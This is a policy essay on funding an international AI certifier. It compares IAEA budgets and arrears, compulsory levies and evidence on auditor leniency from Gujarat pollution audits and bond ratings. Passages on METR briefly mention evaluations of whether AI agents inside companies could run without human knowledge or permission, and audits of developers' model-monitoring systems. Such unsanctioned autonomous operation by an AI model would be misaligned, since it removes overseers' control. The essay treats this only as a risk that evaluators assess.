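The IAEA's safeguards budget is a plausible guide to the cost of an AI certifier. After reviewing the budgets of 20 international organisations, Curl estimated that an AI body that enforces standards would cost $50 million to $500 million a year. He would also let it charge for audits, but expected only about $10 million from this, with some 45 companies paying around $200,000 each. His audit price is probably too low for testing a frontier model in 2026, but governments would still have to cover most of the budget unless fees were much higher.

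### Zero growth and voluntary money

Governments that can afford a certifier may still refuse to let its budget grow. APLN traces the IAEA's budget problems to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of mainly Western contributors that has tried since the 1960s to restrain spending by international organisations. In the 1980s the group began pressing for zero real growth, which lets a budget rise only with inflation. It later moved to zero nominal growth, which freezes the budget in cash terms. At 3% inflation, a frozen budget loses about 14% of its buying power in five years.

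The IAEA kept to zero real growth in *The Agency’s Budget Update for 2025*. Its next budget, *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, has zero nominal growth and sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. The EU has warned that a series of these budgets means real cuts while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards increases. According to another EU statement, the agency's internal auditors found that the pressure may scatter its efforts. A frozen budget would hurt an AI certifier sooner, because its testers would have to keep up with models that gain new abilities every few months.

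Members often fill the gap with voluntary contributions. In 2024, assessed contributions provided €423.3 million, or 58%, of the IAEA's €724.1 million in revenue. Assessed revenue rose by 2% that year, while monetary voluntary contributions fell by 11.4%. Some governments that insist on small regular budgets pay extra for the programmes they like, which gives them more say over priorities than their vote does. The United States has long been a large voluntary donor, and APLN says China has become a significant one.

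The World Health Organization (WHO) depends much more heavily on voluntary contributions, which made up over 75% of its annual budget when Curl wrote in 2024 and which donors could withdraw at any time. Some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare COVID-19 a global emergency because it feared losing Chinese money. Curl reports this as their opinion, and it is hard to prove, since caution and poor information could have caused the same delay. But an AI certifier would face the same suspicion whenever it approved a donor's leading company. Curl proposes that an AI body should be able to perform its core functions even if every voluntary contribution disappeared. The WHO would fail this standard badly, and the IAEA would struggle to meet it because it relies on voluntary money for much of its nuclear security work.

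### Withholding dues and leaving

Assessed contributions are formally compulsory, but an international body cannot seize money from a government that doesn't pay. In November 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that late payments had caused a serious cash shortage. The EU (2025) said that all of its members had paid. By the spring the agency was owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, which the EU called unprecedented.

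In June 2026, Grossi said that the IAEA could fund its operations only until the middle of August. The EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) reports that more than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid that year's dues. Inspections were continuing in September, when APLN wrote that both the United States and China had increasingly failed to pay on time. Carlson and Tilemann call the delays "bullying behaviour" but do not say how much either country owes.

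The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), another UN agency, has figures for each country. FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) gives them as of 31 May. Members pay partly in dollars and partly in euros.

| Country | Share of 2026 dues | Owed for 2026 | Owed for earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | $65.9 million and €43.7 million | $90.3 million and €58.3 million |
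| China | 20% | $57.2 million and €39.7 million | Nothing |

The American debt comes to well over two years' dues. FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2025) shows that the United States paid $44.3 million and €29.1 million during 2025 but still owed about a full year's dues for 2025 at the end of December, so the money seems to have gone towards older debts. China had paid for 2025 in full by then, but it appears to pay late in the year. The CTBTO, which monitors the ban on nuclear tests, also did not list China among the countries that had paid in full by 23 August in its *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). Late payment is less damaging than non-payment, but a certifier would still have to pay its staff before the money arrived.

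The penalties for paying late are mild. A member of the IAEA loses its vote once it is more than two years behind. The largest payer has a base rate of 25%, so it could withhold about half of the agency's annual budget before losing its vote. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, charges interest on late dues at 3% a year from the fourth month and 6% from the seventh. On a debt of $90 million, the 6% rate would cost about $5 million a year, which is not much to a government that is withholding money in protest.

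Large debts can also give the debtor more influence. Members owed the UN $1.586 billion in regular dues on 1 December 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The UN then adopted a budget for 2026 that abolished 2,900 posts. The United States praised the smaller budget and said that it expected further reforms in the next two budgets. The debts were not the only cause, since other members also supported cutting costs, but an organisation that is short of cash is less able to resist its debtors' demands.

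A member can also leave. In January 2026 the United States completed its withdrawal from the WHO, which President Trump had ordered a year earlier, and he directed his government to withdraw from 66 international bodies. The IAEA was not among them, but international organisations can no longer treat American membership as permanent.

### Washington and Beijing, or their companies

Government funding would not make a certifier less dependent on its largest payers. If five developers split the budget equally, any two of them would provide 40% of it. The United States and China together provide a larger share of the IAEA's budget.

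Governments have some advantages as payers. A government that pays late still owes the money, but a developer that leaves a voluntary body owes nothing. Governments also withhold dues for reasons mostly unrelated to any particular inspection, such as domestic budget fights or a general dislike of the UN, whereas a developer with a model under review cares about the decision on that model. APLN argues that late payers may gain undue influence over the IAEA's programmes and priorities, but gives no example of an inspector changing a finding because of money.

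That record may not carry over to AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons, and the recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open. The United States and China, the IAEA's two largest payers, are among those powers, so they mostly fund inspections of other countries. An AI certifier would spend most of its time judging American and Chinese models, and each government would have reasons to protect its own companies from a refusal or to welcome one for its rival's. Curl expects any decision that seems to shift the balance of power towards one country to upset the other. He therefore wants dues that do not depend on goodwill, but the IAEA's experience suggests that even compulsory dues depend on it.

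The US government has shown that it will restrict its own developers. But Ramzanali and Lenhart write that informal negotiations ended, within weeks, both the June order against Anthropic's models and a reported White House restriction on OpenAI's next release. A certifier that relied on American dues might be drawn into similar negotiations, with its budget among the subjects.

Governments still look like the better payers for writing standards. The work needs experts more than expensive computing, and the countries that usually pay on time could support it without the two largest members, the United States and China. On the UN scale, the other countries owe about 58% of the total. A certifier could fit its standards work within that share, keep a cash reserve for late payments, and use American and Chinese dues for work it could postpone. Testing frontier models would be much harder to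 protect this way, because it costs more and needs access to models that American and Chinese developers control.

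## The case for a compulsory levy paid into a common pool

A law can make developers pay for testing without letting them choose the tester or bargain over the price. The law sets the charge, and a third party collects and spends the money. A developer owes the same amount the following year even if it dislikes a verdict. Meta would also have to pay, although SAFA's first assessments would probably leave it out.

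A compulsory levy takes money from the companies that create the risk, as Hassabis and Google want. It also keeps those companies out of spending decisions, which addresses the concern of people who would rather use taxes. But whoever sets the levy gains power over the budget. Audit regulation, online platforms and oil shipping have similar levies, and setting the total and the formula has caused more trouble than companies refusing to pay.

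### The AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund. Koivula works at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie at SaferAI, both non-profits concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that leading developers each pay in 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which covers lasting assets such as data centres and chips. The fund, rather than the developer, would then choose and pay the assessors.

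They estimate that this would come to "approximately $10 to 50 million" but don't say whether that is per company or in total. It must be per company, because they put the capital spending of top companies at $19 billion to $100 billion, and 0.05% of that is $9.5 million to $50 million. Five companies would pay between about $48 million and $250 million a year in total. That falls in the lower half of Curl's estimate for an AI body that enforces standards, and it is far more than the Frontier Model Forum's existing AI Safety Fund has raised.

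An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems. The AI Safety Fund began in a similar way, with the Meridian Institute as its outside manager. The new fund would set entry requirements for assessors, approve their methods, rotate those who worked with a single company, and give assessors a protected way to report interference.

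Capital spending is an awkward basis for the levy. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may have little capital spending, however large its training runs. A company that builds its own data centres would have to decide how much of each one counts as general-purpose AI, and it would save money by choosing a low figure. A developer's total spending on computing, bought or rented, would be a fairer measure.

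The bigger weakness is that the fund would be voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding companies together and provide the first money. Their model is TÜV, the German system of independent safety inspection, which began after a boiler explosion killed someone at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. A pool stops a developer from punishing its assessor by cancelling a contract, but the developer could still leave the pool and take its share of the budget with it. Koivula and Tlaie hope that liability laws and cheaper insurance will make companies want assessments, but neither would oblige a company to pay into the fund.

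### How US companies fund the audit regulator

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. It funded the board mainly through a compulsory annual "accounting support fee", paid by listed companies and securities brokers rather than by the audit firms the board inspects.

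The PCAOB sets its budget first and calculates the fee from it. The SEC must approve both. According to the SEC, the total fee cannot exceed the budgeted expenses that the law allows the board to recover. The PCAOB divides the listed companies' share of the fee among them by market value and exempts the smallest. In 2026 that share is $280.3 million, so a company with 1% of the payers' combined market value would owe about $2.8 million.

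The PCAOB collects the fee itself, and its rules make it hard to avoid. An auditor may not sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts while the company has an overdue fee, and a listed company needs that opinion. An AI law could similarly bar accredited assessors from working for a developer with overdue fees, which would be effective if the developer needed an assessor to release a model. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, also sends the board's fines to scholarships for accounting students, so the board earns nothing from finding more faults.

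The payers have little control over this income, but the SEC has a lot. In January 2026 it approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before (Ho, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). The fee fell by 18.4%, to $306 million. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*, the PCAOB made the cuts under pressure from the SEC. Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026* reported that the board expected to lose 47 staff during the year, leaving 817.

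King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* quotes the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, who said the PCAOB's fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers" and therefore needs careful oversight. A body that can compel thousands of companies to pay it should have to justify its spending, and the PCAOB may still be able to do its job after a 9.4% cut. But its budget shrank even though no company refused to pay. House Republicans had gone further in 2025, when they tried to use a budget bill to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the bill could not include the provision.

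If developers could no longer withhold money from a certifier, they would have good reason to lobby the agency that approved its budget. A law could make such lobbying harder by fixing the budget for several years at a time.

A levy can also raise too much. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks and charges them for it. On 1 December 2026 it announced a 25% cut in several of its rates for 2027 because its surplus had grown well beyond its needs, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OCC Reduces Assessment Rates For National Banks And Federal Savings Associations* (2026). The AI Assessment Fund could have the same problem, because its income would double if AI capital spending doubled, whether or not there was twice as much testing to do. The PCAOB's method is less likely to raise too much, because it divides an approved budget among the payers instead of applying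 a fixed rate to their spending.

### The EU's fee on large platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their owners pay for the supervision through an annual fee. The Commission estimates its costs and divides them among the services, mainly by number of users. The Act caps what each company owes at 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous financial year.

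Koivula and Tlaie suggest the same percentage, but of spending rather than profit, which can produce a very different bill. A company that spent $100 billion on AI data centres and made no profit would owe $50 million to the AI Assessment Fund and nothing to the Commission. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that Meta expected a bill of €11 million for 2024. Under the cap, a company needs a net income of at least €22 billion to owe that much.

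A company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has, and the Commission spreads the missing money over the others. *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (Catenaa, 2025) reported that the two companies called this unfair to profitable firms. Their complaint was self-interested but reasonable, and it would be much stronger in frontier AI. A developer can spend more on computing than it earns for years while it trains the kind of model that needs testing. Under the EU's profit-based cap, its profitable rivals would pay for the tests. A cap based on revenue would avoid most of this problem.

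The two companies took the Commission to court over their fees for 2023. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set them, but for a narrower reason. According to *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on the two judgments from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Commission had counted users with a common method based on data from outside companies and attached this method to each company's fee decision. The General Court held that the method was "an essential and indispensable element" of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a more formal kind of EU rule that the European Parliament or the member governments can block.

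Meta and TikTok won the case but got no refund, and the court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay. The court kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final so that the Commission could correct the method and issue new decisions.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Commission could comply either by putting the counting method in a new delegated act or by adding it to the 2023 regulation that already governs the fees. The losing side had two months and ten days to appeal. If it did not appeal, the Commission had until about late November 2026 to comply.

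The mistake did little damage because a court could order a correction without cutting off the money. An international certifier would need similar protection. Developers could argue for years about how to count computing power or which revenue comes from AI, so the founding treaty should settle as much of the method for calculating the levy as possible. The treaty would also need to create a tribunal for disputes over bills, because international organisations are usually immune from national courts and a developer with nowhere to appeal would probably complain to its own government.

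### New York's charge on frontier developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will make large frontier developers pay for their own oversight. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost. The charge applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report serious safety incidents but owe no share.

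The state's Department of Financial Services will charge the large developers the cost of administering the Act "in pro rata shares". The Act does not say what the shares should be proportional to, and the choice could make a large difference. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budget provides $10.4 million for staff and computer systems to implement the Act. If the department recovered the full amount from five developers in equal shares, each would pay about $2.1 million. If the shares were proportional to revenue, a developer with half of the group's combined revenue would pay $5.2 million. The office in charge of the Act can choose the basis for the shares by regulation. The department already charges the banks and insurers it supervises, so it has some experience with this problem.

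A developer that does not pay on time may face a penalty equal to the amount it owes. It also loses the right to operate its frontier models in New York, which is a far greater loss. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, $2.1 million is about 0.4% of revenue, so it is clearly better off paying.

The cost is low because the new oversight office will handle registrations, safety frameworks and incident reports but will not certify models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a separate centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems independently, backed by $55 million in donations and capital. New York therefore plans to charge developers for supervision but fund testing mostly from other sources. The Act is a useful precedent for a compulsory charge, but it offers little evidence on whether developers would accept one large enough to pay for frontier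 testing.

The charge also may not survive a federal challenge. A Trump executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they think obstruct a light national standard. New York's law could be a prime target, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If the federal government got the whole Act overturned, developers would no longer have to pay.

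### How a treaty can reach the payer

New York can bill any company that does business there. A treaty binds states, so its drafters need another way to collect money from companies. The treaties on oil spills and chemical weapons each use a different method.

When an oil tanker causes a spill, its owner's insurance pays first, up to a limit. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds then cover much of the damage above that limit. The main fund operates under a 1992 treaty, and its money comes from oil companies and other businesses, not from governments. Any person or company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year must contribute. The members' assembly decides how much the fund needs, and each contributor owes a fixed sum per tonne received.

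The fund relies on governments for work that an international body cannot do alone. Each member state tells the fund which companies received enough oil to owe money, and how much they received. The fund then bills those companies directly and can sue any that do not pay. The state must make the obligation enforceable under its own law. The money never enters a national budget, so a finance ministry cannot withhold it in a dispute with the fund.

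A similar treaty for AI would require each government to report which companies had trained models above the threshold and how much computing they had used. The certifier would bill the companies, and national courts would enforce payment. The oil treaty also allows a state to take over its companies' obligation to pay, which might suit a government that did not want its developers dealing directly with a foreign body.

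The weak point is reporting. Some members have repeatedly failed to submit their oil reports, and the fund cannot easily bill a company it doesn't know about. A training run inside a private data centre would be easier to omit from a report than an oil shipment, which leaves many records with ships and ports.

Membership is a more serious problem. The United States never joined the 1992 fund, and it pays for spills in its waters partly through a domestic tax on oil. China joined only for Hong Kong and later set up its own fund for the mainland. The oil fund can operate without the United States and mainland China because many other countries import large amounts of oil. A frontier AI levy that excluded American and mainland Chinese companies would apply to almost no companies.

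Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states pay instead. A country that declares a stockpile of chemical weapons must pay to destroy it, and must normally also pay the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for checking the storage and destruction. The charge is based on the actual cost of the inspections. But the OPCW pays for inspections of ordinary chemical factories from its regular budget, to which all members contribute on a scale based on the UN's.

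The rule for stockpiles has some appeal for AI. If the United States and China had to pay for tests of their own developers' models, poorer countries would not have to, and each government could decide whether to recover the money from its companies. But in the early 2000s, countries with stockpiles were slow to repay the OPCW for inspection costs, which contributed to a cash shortage. A state that pays for each day of inspection also has a reason to argue for fewer days and smaller teams.

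The income was also bound to run out, because it depended on countries having weapons left to destroy. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in July 2023. An AI certifier is unlikely to run out of models to test, but under the OPCW's rule its income would still rise and fall with the number of inspections. The oil fund's charge has no such link, because companies pay for each tonne of oil they receive, whether or not any of it spills.

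### Who would collect the money

The main objection to an international levy is that governments rarely let an international body tax their companies. Taxation is one of the powers parliaments guard most closely, and voters can't easily remove the officials of an international organisation. One exception is the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, which from the 1950s collected a levy directly from coal and steel producers. The treaty limited the levy to 1% of the average value of their output unless the member governments agreed to more. But unlike the United States and China, the members were a small group of neighbouring countries that had chosen to pool some of their sovereignty.

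A recent attempt in shipping shows how strong the resistance can be. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization approved a draft scheme to charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions above set limits and pay the money into its own fund. The Trump administration attacked it as a global tax and threatened its supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. That October, members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. An AI levy would fall on far fewer companies, but many of them would be American, and some are among the most valuable in the world.

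Supporters of a levy can reply that the certifier does not have to collect it. Each government could charge its own developers under its own law and pass the money on. France has done something similar since 2006 with a tax on airline tickets, part of which has gone to Unitaid, an international agency that helps poorer countries get treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. The French state collects the tax from airlines and can change how much of it Unitaid receives.

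That flexibility makes national collection easier for governments to accept, but it also weakens the levy. If the US government collected the money and then decided each year whether to send it, the certifier would be as exposed to late American payments as the FAO is. American budget law adds to the risk because money that a federal agency receives goes to the Treasury by default, and Congress has to approve spending it. Congress would have to pass a law to exempt the levy.

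A safer design would have national law create the debt and the developer pay the certifier directly, as oil companies pay the compensation fund. A US agency could still check the calculation and approve the total, which would probably also help the levy survive a challenge in American courts. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a charge on telecommunications companies that funds services such as rural phone lines and school internet access. A private non-profit estimates the cost and collects the money, but the Federal Communications Commission, a government agency, makes the final decision. The Court might be less willing to uphold a levy whose amount an international certifier set on its own.

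Under such an arrangement, a US agency could restrict the certifier's budget as the SEC restricted the PCAOB's, and a Chinese agency would presumably expect the same power. The treaty could limit the damage by setting a minimum budget that neither could reduce alone. Each government would then have to accept a minimum charge on its own companies that it could not lower alone, which is very close to giving up taxing power, something governments have been reluctant to do.

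## Does an assessor go easy on the firm that pays it?

The case for a common pool assumes that assessors favor the firms that hire them. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment with pollution audits in India, in a market where firms choose their own auditors from several competitors. Outside audits of American AI developers will probably work in much the same way at first, but with a single international certifier, developers would have no competing assessors to choose from.

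### Why a paid assessor might be lenient

An assessor that reports bad news may lose the client. Suppose a critical report has a 50% chance of losing the assessor a client worth $5 million in future profit. Writing it then costs the assessor $2.5 million on average. If a false report has only a 2% chance of being detected, the penalty would have to exceed $125 million to make honesty more profitable. These figures are illustrative, but few audit firms have $125 million to lose, so heavy fines cannot make up for a very low chance of detection.

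Letting developers choose their assessor can also bias the results when every assessor is honest. Competent assessors will disagree about whether a model's safeguards are good enough, because the tests leave a lot to judgement. A developer that knows how assessors have ruled in the past can hire the one that is usually most lenient. Strict assessors then lose business, and assessments become more lenient overall even though no assessor has changed their standards.

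The management scholar Max Bazerman and his colleagues argue that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If they are right, new payment rules would achieve little as long as auditors still worked closely with the firms they examined.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The scheme already had several of the safeguards that people now suggest for AI. Auditors need a certificate from the state and must renew it every two years. No firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that files false reports can lose its certificate.

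These safeguards did not produce reliable audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the reports unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

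The researchers worked with the state regulator to change the scheme in 2009 and 2010. They studied all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to hire a private auditor, randomly assigning 233 to new rules and leaving 240 under the old ones.

The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. This covered the cost of a proper audit and left a modest profit.
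- Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when or where they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700, which kept the average at $900.

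Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check | 0.30 standard deviations too low | About 0.09 too low |
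| Readings of airborne particles that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

A standard deviation measures how much readings normally vary, and "just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The new rules removed about 80% of the false reports, but auditors still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

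In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules. The result is therefore not explained by better auditors volunteering for the new scheme. It is also the best answer to Bazerman's pessimism, because the same firms became much more honest when their incentives changed.

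Plants under the new rules then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up. The size of the average reduction is a bit uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

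### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks. The sample was too small to test each change separately.

The timing suggests that accuracy pay made auditors more honest, though the researchers did not randomise it separately. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, probably because the plants were getting cleaner, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. The other group showed no similar jump. The researchers also found tentative signs that back-checks had their own effect, since auditors under the old rules reported more accurately after the colleges had visited one of their plants.

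Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work well alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants would keep looking for lenient ones. If auditors were paid more but not back-checked, they could take the money and carry on as before. The Gujarat experiment as a whole is strong evidence against letting firms choose and pay their own auditors, but it would only weakly support a plan for AI that copied just the central payment.

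The package was also fairly cheap. The researchers estimated its gross cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, although they call these figures far from definitive. They warn that the improvement could fade after two years if, for example, auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

### Bond ratings and the value of a good name

Companies and banks that issue bonds pay agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) to rate the risk of default. Investors used to pay for the ratings. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974, so for a few years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

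*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings on average than S&P did. The difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers too. S&P became more generous only with bonds that were expected to bring larger fees or came from weaker borrowers, the cases where an agency would gain most from leniency.

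Two more recent studies that Duflo and colleagues cite had similar findings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency that charges issuers with one that charges investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by a pool of loans or other debts. The staff who monitored existing ratings judged more accurately than the team that worked with issuers, and the difference between the two groups' judgements predicted later downgrades. In a larger 2012 study of 916 of these securities, Griffin and Tang found that before April 2007 about 91% of those rated AAA, the top grade, met only the agency's own standard for AA, the next grade down. Fees may not explain all of this, because the agency's models were also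 too optimistic about the housing market.

The agencies have long replied that selling flattering ratings would hurt their business, because issuers won't pay for ratings that investors don't trust. Covitz and Harrison (2003), two economists at the Federal Reserve, tested this argument on about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. If the agencies protected their clients, they would delay downgrades until after bond prices had fallen. The pattern of prices suggested instead that the agencies' concern for their reputation outweighed the conflict of interest.

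Both sets of findings may be right. An agency that rates thousands of ordinary companies can risk losing any one of them as a client, and every default gives investors a chance to check its record. Complex mortgage securities came from a much smaller number of banks, which kept bringing new deals, and the defaults came together, after the agencies had collected their fees. Frontier AI looks more like the mortgage market, since an assessor would have few clients and the failures that matter most are rare, so it could approve unsafe models for years before anything went wrong.

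In a companion paper, the same researchers found that even in Gujarat, auditors with a better record for accuracy could charge more, but this premium clearly did not stop false reporting.

### Evaluators who refuse developers' money

METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what advanced AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon without taking their money. It relies on donations from foundations and wealthy individuals, along with some money from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

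Developers do give METR many free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for the use of their models. Long tests of a frontier model can use a great many tokens, so this is a valuable payment in kind. METR discloses it, but a developer could withdraw the tokens almost as easily as it could cancel a contract.

Refusing developers' money is harder when an evaluator needs to hire the same people they do. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that METR competes with the labs for staff. Donors have covered the cost for METR, which has a few dozen people, but it is much less clear that they would do so for an international body that had to review every frontier model.

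METR has used its independence to criticize a developer's risk report. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that dealt with AI systems doing AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

METR returned later in the year at Anthropic's invitation, while the company was preparing to list its shares. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, it interviewed staff and studied internal data that Anthropic supplied. The findings came out on 5 November, shortly before the share sale. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed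 Anthropic's own early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much its development was speeding up. An evaluator hoping for a fee from its next contract might have found such unwelcome conclusions harder to publish.

METR still depended on Anthropic for information, and Anthropic controlled what it could print. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but outsiders cannot fully check its reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this criticism but defended the redactions. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's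 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the company under review still decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

A pilot earlier in the year shows how dependence on access can affect an evaluator that takes no fees. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risk that AI agents working inside their companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but any of them could leave the pilot without METR announcing the departure, as long as the company left before approving the use of its private information.

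According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR objected to relatively few redactions because it wanted to keep good relations with the companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither central to the assessment nor easy to defend, and it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good practice. But an evaluator that did not need the companies' permission to return would have had less reason to consider their feelings. A rule against developer fees would not remove this pressure.

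### Embedded evaluators and hired auditors

On 12 September 2026, Amodei said Anthropic would give third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do something similar. McCandlish later made clear that the review METR published in November was separate from this commitment.

These embedded evaluators could see models long before release, as well as models that a company uses only internally. A company would also be embarrassed to break a public promise of permanent access. But ETV Bharat's report of the two announcements does not specify who will select or pay the evaluators. Each company made its promise independently, so each will probably choose its own evaluators at first. If it also pays them, the arrangement will have the main weakness of Gujarat's old rules. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff every day are also likely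 to develop the kind of loyalty that Bazerman describes.

Six companies signed the White House accord on AI in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company agrees to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, which checks whether the company's systems for monitoring its models and detecting problems work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement does not set up a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single way of testing. Each developer can therefore choose its own auditor and, presumably, pay it.

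The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure the company fixes any problems. This gives some protection from executives who want to release a model quickly. The protection would be stronger if the committee also hired the auditor and set its fee, as US law already requires for the financial auditors of listed companies. But directors still answer to shareholders, who lose money when a release is late.

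The timetable makes a strict first audit less likely. According to CNA, the companies promised in December to hire auditors by the end of that month, but they have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place. An auditor could therefore start work before its client has finished writing the standards. The client also has a lot of influence over those standards, because the signatories meet regularly to agree on them among themselves.

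Illinois lawmakers have taken up audit duties for AI developers, and California lawmakers have taken up registration for AI auditors. Under Gujarat's old pollution audit scheme, the law required audits and the state certified the auditors, yet almost three in ten readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Requiring audits creates demand for them, and registration can keep out incompetent firms, but neither changes the auditor's incentives as long as the developer selects and pays it.

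### When there is only one certifier

If there were only one international certifier, a developer that disliked it could not take its business to a rival. The two main pressures in Gujarat, firms shopping for a lenient auditor and auditors' fear of losing clients, would be much weaker. Evidence from bond ratings suggests that the lack of a rival would help. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch grew into a serious competitor, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings and became worse at predicting defaults.

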